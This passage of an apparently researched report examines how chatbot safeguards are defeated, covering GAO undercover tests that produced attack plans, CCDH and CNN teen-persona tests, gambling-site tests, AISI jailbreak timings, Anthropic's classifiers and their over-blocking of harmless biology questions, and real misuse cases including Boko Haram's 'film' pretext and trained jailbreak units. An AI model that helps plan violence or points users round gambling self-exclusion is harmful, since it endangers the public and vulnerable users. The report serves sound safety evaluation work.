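GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was accurate. Walsh told Cybernews that investigators showed the explosives instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Experts also confirmed that the attacks on the grid would have had an effect. For safety, the investigators modified some of the checks and left some instructions untested, according to IBTimes UK. GAO called the plans "largely viable", meaning that the information could help someone plan an attack, but it did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

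The checks also found inaccurate maps, answers that overlooked physical barriers, and one plan whose proposed date didn't match the event it relied on. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had minor problems but that the explosives plans were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. The wrong date seems to contradict this, because FedScoop counts only two plans with exact dates and Homeland Security News Wire says that both were explosives plans. Walsh's description probably fits the instructions for the device better than the plans as a whole. The error hardly makes the result less worrying, since an attacker could have corrected the date in minutes.

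GAO did not publish the instructions or the prompts that produced them, and it did not say which platform produced which plan. Even so, Walsh said there was "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work at all. The secrecy is easy to defend, but outsiders must trust GAO's judgement of how much the chatbots contributed, and the companies are limited in what they can fix. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, and according to Scripps News it asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

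### The companies' objections

All four companies sent GAO written responses. IBTimes UK, MeriTalk and CBS News between them record the main objections and what GAO said in return:

| Objection | GAO's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of the investigation |
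| Anthropic: there were too few trials, and the platforms had different scenarios | GAO agreed that the results were not statistically significant and did not support comparisons |
| Google and others: the tests used earlier models | GAO agreed that the tests captured a point in time |
| OpenAI: GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own, outside research and GAO's analysis | The report's methodology gives more information, and ChatGPT did in the end provide information that someone could use in an attack |

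The lack of a comparison with web search weakens GAO's wider conclusions the most. GAO says the details "were not novel" and many are on the internet, so its case for concern rests largely on speed. It says plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours. But the weeks or months are an estimate, because no one timed a similar team working without a chatbot, and GAO told Anthropic it had not set out to measure speed. GAO also believes the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. This is plausible but needs the same comparison, which trials that measure uplift make by including a group without a chatbot.

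The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that the safeguards failed. Google's public policy, for example, prohibits outputs that enable dangerous activities, largely regardless of whether the same facts are available in a library.

The small number of trials only slightly weakens GAO's findings, because GAO did not try to rank the products or estimate how often they fail.

The results came out about half a year after the tests, so they were somewhat out of date, as any undercover test of a product that changes every few months will be. Every company says its product has improved since. SpaceXAI told GAO that it had improved every layer of its technology, including training the model to refuse requests whose criminal intent is hidden. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point to ABC News after the release,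 mentioning the GPT-6 family. These claims may well be true, but they come from the companies themselves, and newer models are not always safer. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, was far more willing than its predecessor to argue for terrible acts.

OpenAI's question about where the details came from got the least satisfactory reply. The investigators also used outside sources and their own expertise, so it is possible that ChatGPT supplied some usable information, as GAO says, and that people supplied much of what turned it into a plan. Readers can't tell what a less knowledgeable person would have ended up with unless the two contributions are separated.

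According to FedScoop, SpaceXAI also said that it moderates different kinds of users differently, and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. A user with a free account might therefore have faced tighter controls, but this offers limited reassurance because someone planning an attack can also pay for a subscription.

### OpenAI's replay of the requests

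OpenAI also ran its own test, giving its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 responses that OpenAI had reviewed. Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to OpenAI, three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and Astra refused the prompts that had produced them. Nobody has independently verified this test.

Even if the results are accurate, a replay is an easier test than the original because GAO's investigators changed their approach when they met a refusal, whereas a replayed prompt stays the same. Astra's refusals show that the old wording no longer works, but not what the investigators would have obtained from Astra in another 12 hours of trying.

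If the three faulty responses were among the 325, they made up just under 1% of the total. Similarly, Walsh said that representatives of an unnamed company had told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection towards something less harmful. He said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

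The same set of conversations can have a compliance rate near 1% and still be a complete failure, because a persistent user needs only a few good answers and can ignore the refusals. GAO and OpenAI also counted different things. A question that shows no illicit intent, like the shopkeeper's, can get an answer that complies with OpenAI's policy and still helps fill out a plan. GAO counted anything useful to an attacker, so its investigators could find a plan in responses that OpenAI considered almost entirely acceptable.

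### After the release

GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products, not a government programme. The response has come mainly from Hassan, who is due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. CBS News reports that one of her first hearings will concern AI risks. She has called for stronger safeguards before a model's release, regular updates and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity. FedScoop reports that she is also considering requiring more rigorous safety testing.

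In his later interview with Cybernews, Walsh said a chatbot could not go to the shop for an attacker, but he expected agents to take on more of the work. GAO's tests covered only information, so they don't measure that risk.

### Ten chatbots and an invented teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN published a larger test in March 2026. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. They used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, lists school shootings, bombings of religious buildings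 and assassinations among the scenarios.

ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the testers' prompts contained clues about what kind of person was supposedly asking, such as racist cues, antisemitic ideas and the slang of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women. The conversation as a whole therefore gave good reason for caution about the next question, even if that question would have been harmless from somebody else.

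Eight of the ten chatbots nevertheless assisted in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not. Briefly's short digest, *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, gives refusal rates of 68% for Claude and 54% for My AI.

CCDH also counted how often each chatbot discouraged the user. To count, a response had to recognise the violent intent and warn about the consequences. Claude did this in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. If Claude's refusal and discouragement rates cover the same responses, at least 8% of those responses warned the user but did not refuse.

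Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, concluded that the risk is "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as proof that the technology exists. The results show that a general-purpose chatbot on sale in late 2025 could refuse far more of these requests than its competitors did. But by Briefly's figure, Claude failed to refuse almost a third of the time, so "entirely" goes beyond the evidence. Claude was also one of the four products whose safeguards GAO's investigators got past a few months later. A chatbot that usually refuses openly worrying requests may still help someone who disguises their purpose and keeps trying.

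Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini. It said its own review found that the current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web would provide. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Google's point about public availability resembles Anthropic's objection to GAO, but it is weaker here because a chatbot that gives a boy the location of a public building just after he has hinted at an attack has missed the hint, even if the location is on any map. Google has a stronger argument about how much the answers would have helped, since a high share of assisting responses doesn't measure how much more they helped the user than a search engine would have.

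The test doesn't fit neatly on the four-step scale. Strictly speaking, the testers used false context because they lied about who they were. But people normally invent an identity to make a request look more acceptable, and this one made it look worse. The prompts used no professional excuse or disguise to get the model to comply. If a real teenager with the same views had written the same words, they would be ordinary prompting, which takes no skill.

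That makes the test a much better match than GAO's for what an unskilled user could do. Its percentages still apply only to conversations about violence that CCDH designed, and most teenagers never have such a conversation. They may also understate how much help a more guarded user could get, because that user would leave out the clues and give the chatbot less reason to refuse.

### Casinos on request

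The Guardian's test, also from March 2026, concerned unlicensed casinos, a much more everyday kind of illegality. The newspaper worked with Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists. According to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), they put six prompts about unlicensed casinos in the UK to Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all five could be pushed to recommend illegal sites.

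The chatbots seem to have needed little pushing. ABP Live's *AI Chatbots Now Suggest Illegal Casinos* reports that they named several offshore operators when the reporters asked for the "best" online casinos. These operators were licensed in small jurisdictions such as Curaçao but were not authorised to serve the UK. Several chatbots compared the sites' bonuses, and some also gave advice on avoiding checks on the source of a customer's money, which are meant to catch stolen funds and stop people from gambling more than they can afford.

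*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a wider version of the test, run by Investigate Europe. Over two weeks, reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, using the local language. The seven were the Guardian's five plus Claude and Mistral AI's Le Chat. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe.

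Some prompts asked outright for a way round a protection. When the reporters asked for the top casinos outside Gamstop, a British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem bar themselves from every licensed site, all seven chatbots recommended sites that people could use to get round the scheme. Across the test, Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. Some of the others added warnings. ChatGPT told users to make their own safety checks, and Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks in France while saying that it did not encourage their use.

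OpenAI described the same test very differently. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour and that it had done so here, providing "factual information and lawful alternatives". Peigné and Portocarrero record ChatGPT listing casinos outside Gamstop. Both sides may be describing the same replies, since a list of names is factual information. But the names are most of what someone needs to get round their own ban. The court-record tests counted any assistance as compliance, so by their standard a list would count even with a warning attached.

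Other prompts asked for nothing illegal. When reporters in Greece asked ChatGPT for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, it promoted ten, all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist. The user could lawfully gamble at a licensed site, so the chatbot needed to identify licensed sites rather than refuse. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a research organisation in Portugal, blames the training text. He argues that illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages to capture search results, and that models learn from them. Live web searches could have the same effect, since Microsoft says that Copilot draws on various websites. More refusal training would probably do little about either problem. Checking recommendations against regulators' lists would address them more directly.

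The test used plain requests, so it comes closest to ordinary use. A person who has signed up to Gamstop and wants to gamble again could type the same question. This task differs from planning an attack because the operator, not the user, needs the licence, and the user may be the main victim. The harm can still be severe. An inquest in 2026 found that illegal gambling sites were part of the circumstances that led to a British man's suicide in 2024, although the reports do not connect his death with a chatbot.

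The three-quarters figure depends on the mix of questions the reporters chose. Requests for casinos without age or identity checks invite answers that name unlicensed casinos, so the figure probably overstates how often someone who just asks about online gambling would be sent to an illegal site.

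## How much effort experts need to defeat safeguards

The reporters looking for unlicensed casinos needed little effort. Expert red-teamers test safeguards on much better defended subjects, often with the company's cooperation, and some record how long it takes them. They mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a system's safeguards across nearly all requests in a forbidden area. Anyone planning something complicated will have many follow-up questions, and a universal jailbreak saves them from getting around a new refusal each time.

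### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried to break. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

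Experts needed far longer to defeat some safeguards than others. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and over seven hours to break the later one's, about 40 times as long. Once developed, the two attacks worked about equally well.

The 40-fold difference arises partly because the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new method for the later one. The 10 minutes spent on the earlier system include finding and applying the published weakness, but not the time somebody else had spent discovering it. Most would-be criminals are much more likely to copy a jailbreak than to invent one, so the loss of the ready-made method probably matters more to them than the extra hours. AISI expects that a novice would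 need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Seven hours is still only a working day for a skilled person. If that person publishes the method, everyone else can use it in minutes until the company fixes the weakness. AISI attributes the progress partly to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly, and also to better safety training and real-time monitoring.

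Each of AISI's two times is for finding a single attack, and luck affects how long that takes. AISI also doesn't name the systems, which may have come from different companies. If they did, the figures don't show how much any one company improved. GAO's investigators took less than 12 hours per chatbot, but their time isn't comparable with AISI's because they were collecting usable information for a simulated attack and didn't need a universal method.

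### What classifiers added

The safeguards that AISI credits include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" here is a list of rules about which content in a dangerous field to block and which to allow, and is separate from the document that guides Claude's general behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for a later version, the company writes the rules, uses them to produce training examples and trains the classifier on those examples. Anthropic can then change what the classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining it.

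Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which VentureBeat reports was not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

People are harder to defend against than a fixed list of prompts because they can learn from each refusal. Anthropic therefore gave independent jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and about two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one. But they attacked a prototype that also refused many harmless questions, and a system can become hard to jailbreak simply by refusing almost everything on a subject. Anthropic had fixed most of the over-refusal by the time it ran the automated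 test, so the low refusal rate was measured on a different version from the one the jailbreakers attacked.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels in February 2025. It withstood attacks for five days. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The company's later summary, which mentions a bug bounty that produced one universal jailbreak, seems to combine the paid test with the public demonstration.

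The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, appeared in January 2026. It combines classifiers that check the conversation from outside the model with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway as it processes the text, so reading it takes little extra computing. The paper reports that the combination needed 40 times less computing than the baseline classifier.

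Probes may also help when a chatbot can interpret a disguised request but a weaker filter can't, a problem Wei and colleagues had warned about. A probe uses the chatbot's internal representation of the text, so it may detect a meaning that an outside filter misses.

| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by people | Paid test of a prototype, then a public demonstration | Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming |
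| Universal jailbreaks | None in the paid test, one in the demonstration | None |
| Refusals | 0.38 points more on harmless requests | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The successor looks better in every row, though the refusal figures measure different things. The 0.05% is a share of all user requests, or one in 2,000. Most users never ask about pathogens, so the rate for biologists could be many times higher without changing the average much.

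A universal jailbreak also had to meet a demanding standard, obtaining answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attacker who got seven good answers would have failed, but might still have learned a great deal. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. AISI has no product to sell, so its seven-hour figure is better evidence that defences of this general kind slow experts down.

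Anthropic made a stronger claim when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In a statement three days later, Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours and said the testers included the US government, AISI and several private organisations. It said none of them had found a method that unlocked a wide range of the model's computer-security abilities.

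If that is right, Fable 5 did better than every system covered by AISI's 2025 findings. But the claim comes from Anthropic and concerns computer security, whereas AISI timed its experts on biology. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic didn't specify in its launch announcement whether testers had found partial jailbreaks. Anthropic has since acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry, including its own, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

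Outside checks of such claims depend on the company's permission. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

A chatbot's safeguards may take hours to defeat on one subject and minutes on another. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, gave the times as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI gives two reasons for the gap. Companies design some classifiers for a single subject, which leaves other subjects with only the general safeguards. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block.

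Biology gets the most protection because the possible harm is so great and chatbots can give real help. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write a virology protocol. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who used only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry out the experiment, but the study does include the comparison with web search that GAO's investigation lacked.

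There is no similar effort to protect against the everyday crimes in the court-record tests, such as smuggling and harbouring offenders. Fraud would be particularly hard to cover this way, since a classifier that blocked every message about an overdue payment would be useless to businesses. The seven-hour figure is therefore very weak evidence of how hard it is to get help with ordinary crime. AISI also found that, even within a well-defended subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

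Safeguards vary as much by developer as by subject. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

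The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". A gap of 86 points is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the way CAISI ran the models may have widened it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) rather than through the companies' own services. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models but can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If only DeepSeek's models were run locally, the test left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service, while the US models may have kept some of theirs.

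The 8% figure also comes from testing only one common technique. AISI's record shows that models trained to resist a well-known jailbreak can still be vulnerable to a new one. The CAISI result is better evidence of how easily DeepSeek's safeguards failed than of how well the American models' safeguards would withstand an expert.

A later DeepSeek model did no better. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. A jailbreak published for the previous model still worked without any changes. A low compliance rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence of how much effort an attacker would need.

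More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks either. When AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can understand a language or an encoding that the model monitoring it can't.

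Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. Users can remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers with little effort, and the developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers. Davies says such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Open models limit how long safeguards on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. According to outside data that AISI cites, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. An expert may need seven hours to get forbidden help from a closed model this spring, but by the autumn someone may be able to download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. AISI still thinks the delay is useful because it gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

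### The cost in blocked questions

Much of Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks came from safeguards that also affected people with harmless questions. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. The block is softer than an ordinary refusal because a less capable Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for all protected subjects took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. Like the 0.05% figure for the earlier classifiers, this average is a poor measure of the effect on users who work in those subjects.

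The people affected included students, doctors, and patients trying to understand their symptoms or test results. Anthropic had expected this. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier, and that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

A precise classifier is difficult to build because legitimate research often involves dangerous material. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anyone who wants to misuse such work can describe it as ordinary research, and that description is the classifier's only input.

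In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful content, but gave no figure for the change in how long an expert would need to get past it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the first classifier's extra breadth had made the model much safer or had mainly inconvenienced people.

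Professional biologists gained little from the change. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to give vetted researchers access. The decision would then depend on the user's identity, which is harder to fake than the wording of a request, but researchers would need a private company's approval to use the best tools.

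### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, using a method that Anthropic said was far from a universal jailbreak. The method still led the US government to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic then suspended both models for all users.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the method first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed the issue with US officials, though as part of a broader concern about frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted.

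Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to those working for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that new releases would largely stop if the government applied that standard to every company. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

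The argument about the standard is a good one, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would have kept all of them off the market. But Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If a small gap in such a model's safeguards gives users access to those abilities, it could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's safeguards.

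Anthropic's comparisons with other models suggest this hole did not, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", although this is the company's report of the government's opinion. In its two posts on the affair, Anthropic doesn't say how long Amazon's researchers needed, which would have helped show how much protection the safeguards offered.

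On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier, the government removed the export controls on both models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as it had been from the start.

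Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) adds that the company would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system for jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Under the draft, the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to do devastating damage to a power grid, would get an immediate response. Such a scale might have prevented the June dispute between Anthropic and the government over how serious the finding was, because they had no agreed way to measure it.

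Fable 5.1, which followed in September, blocks 60% fewer harmless computer-security requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change that lets users ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The safeguards still bar the model from writing code that exploits those vulnerabilities.

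## Records of real misuse

Unlike red-teamers, who set out to beat a chatbot's safeguards, offenders only want an answer. US investigators have released the questions users asked in two attacks, in Las Vegas and at Florida State University, and in both the user mostly asked directly. Other records are less detailed and often come from someone with a stake in the impression they give.

### Las Vegas and Florida State

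On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Catalini (2025), in *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, reports that police found questions about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks in his ChatGPT history. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes police slides that also showed him asking where to buy guns and materials along his route.

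OpenAI said ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, but it didn't say ChatGPT had refused anything. The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. It is uncertain how much ChatGPT helped. A week after the explosion, officials still didn't know what had set it off, and thought it might have been the flash from Livelsberger's gun. Livelsberger, a Green Beret, may also have already known a good deal about explosives.

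The Florida State record is much fuller. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at the university's student union. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that the local State Attorney's Office gave reporters more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 6,600 messages from Ikner himself in the year before the attack, and its reporter read every prompt. The two totals are consistent if the larger one includes ChatGPT's replies.

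In the three hours before the shooting, Ikner asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings, and ChatGPT answered each in detail. Most of his prompts over the year were between one word and a couple of sentences long. The prompts from that morning that reporters have published are plain requests with no cover story or disguise.

Few of those questions would look alarming alone. Students ask when the union is busiest to avoid the lunch queue, and gun owners ask how their guns work. But Ikner had told ChatGPT the night before that God had given up on him, and that morning he had already asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. CCDH and CNN's testers later scripted similar conversations, in which earlier messages should have changed the answer to a later one.

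ChatGPT did react to some of Ikner's individual messages. It suggested crisis lines when he said he was suicidal, and WLRN reports that it broke off a sexual role-play when he pushed it further. But it kept answering on the last morning, when the danger lay in the sequence of his messages.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 and said that ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice". CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a public fact can be very useful advice to someone who has just hinted at how he plans to use it.

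### Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge

In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. The German broadcaster DW reports that the attacker had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. That help could have ranged from correcting the spelling to composing the argument. Only the chat log could show how much the chatbot contributed, whether it refused at first, and whether the attacker had presented the text as fiction or schoolwork.

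Eight people died in February 2026 in shootings at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suspect, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, then apparently shot herself. OpenAI's automated tools had flagged her account in June 2025. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that staff who reviewed the conversations urged executives to warn the Canadian police. About a dozen employees debated whether to do so. The company deactivated the account without telling anyone.

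OpenAI says it refers users to the police only when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it did not think her activity met that standard. The company says in CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) that she opened a second account after the ban. Registering again takes no prompting skill, yet it undid the strongest measure OpenAI had taken against her.

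*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI's system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". If so, she can't have hidden the subject very well, which makes a covert jailbreak unlikely, though she could still have presented her requests as fiction. The flag doesn't show how ChatGPT answered. One family alleges that it gave her "information, guidance, and assistance" for planning the attack, but no court has yet tested that claim.

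The families' suits also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its efforts to keep her off ChatGPT, and of letting its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, decide whether to call the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says Lehane had no part in the original decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for the company's failure to report the account. By September 2026 the plaintiffs had 37 claims in progress, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province had also sued by then, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

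About eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, so a test of "imminent" risk was always going to be hard to meet. A lower threshold might have led the police to visit her, but it would also send them to people who write violent fiction or vent about their classmates. Such false alarms are much like over-refusal, except that a wrongly suspected user faces the police and not just an unhelpful reply.

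### Boko Haram's trained users

The attackers in these cases apparently worked alone. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied an organisation, the jihadist insurgency Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. She had worked on the group for almost a decade, and says people needed a lot of trust before they would talk.

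The former members said both of the group's main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong. Some of the problems sound almost innocent out of context. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* mentions fighters working out how to get motorcycles over defensive trenches.

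Chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons and explosives, but the former members described these refusals as manageable. One commander said a user could claim the details were for a film, the simplest kind of false context. If one chatbot still refused, they tried another. They also switched between accounts and asked outside trainers for help. Those trainers, some with links to the Islamic State, had been teaching selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots since about 2023. One reported session had 30 to 50 people. Units of five to 20 members then handled questions for everyone else, and lower-ranking fighters generally had no access.

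Such a group needs only a few skilled people, because novice fighters can hand their questions to a trained unit instead of getting past the safeguards themselves. The unit can also ask again later from another account.

One former member told Juelich that there was nothing they hadn't received an answer on, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Chatbots could still have refused often, if people remember whether they eventually got an answer but not how many attempts it took. The statement also doesn't show that the answers were right.

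All of this evidence rests on what defectors remember and choose to tell. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* and found no platform records or forensic evidence tying the group to the chatbots, and no indication of whether Juelich had asked the companies to confirm the accounts. Juelich acknowledges that she couldn't independently corroborate several claims. Defectors might exaggerate the group's sophistication or play down their own part in it. Since so few fighters had access, some of those interviewed may have known the chatbots mainly through answers relayed by others.

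The former members credited AI with bigger explosions and better use of small units. ASIS International treats this as a sign of uplift, which goes further than the study, since Juelich says she can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. The fighters might have learned much of this anyway from the foreign jihadist network that brought them the chatbots, because weapons skills and battlefield tactics have long spread through the same routes. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, thinks the interviews support the view in his research that AI makes existing methods more effective and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

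The misuse mostly dates from 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. Juelich didn't test whether the old methods still work. ASIS International doubts the companies' claim and cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet. In those tests, models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. How bad that is depends on how many of the prompts a chatbot should refuse, and the trench question suggests it shouldn't refuse all of them.

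### What the companies catch

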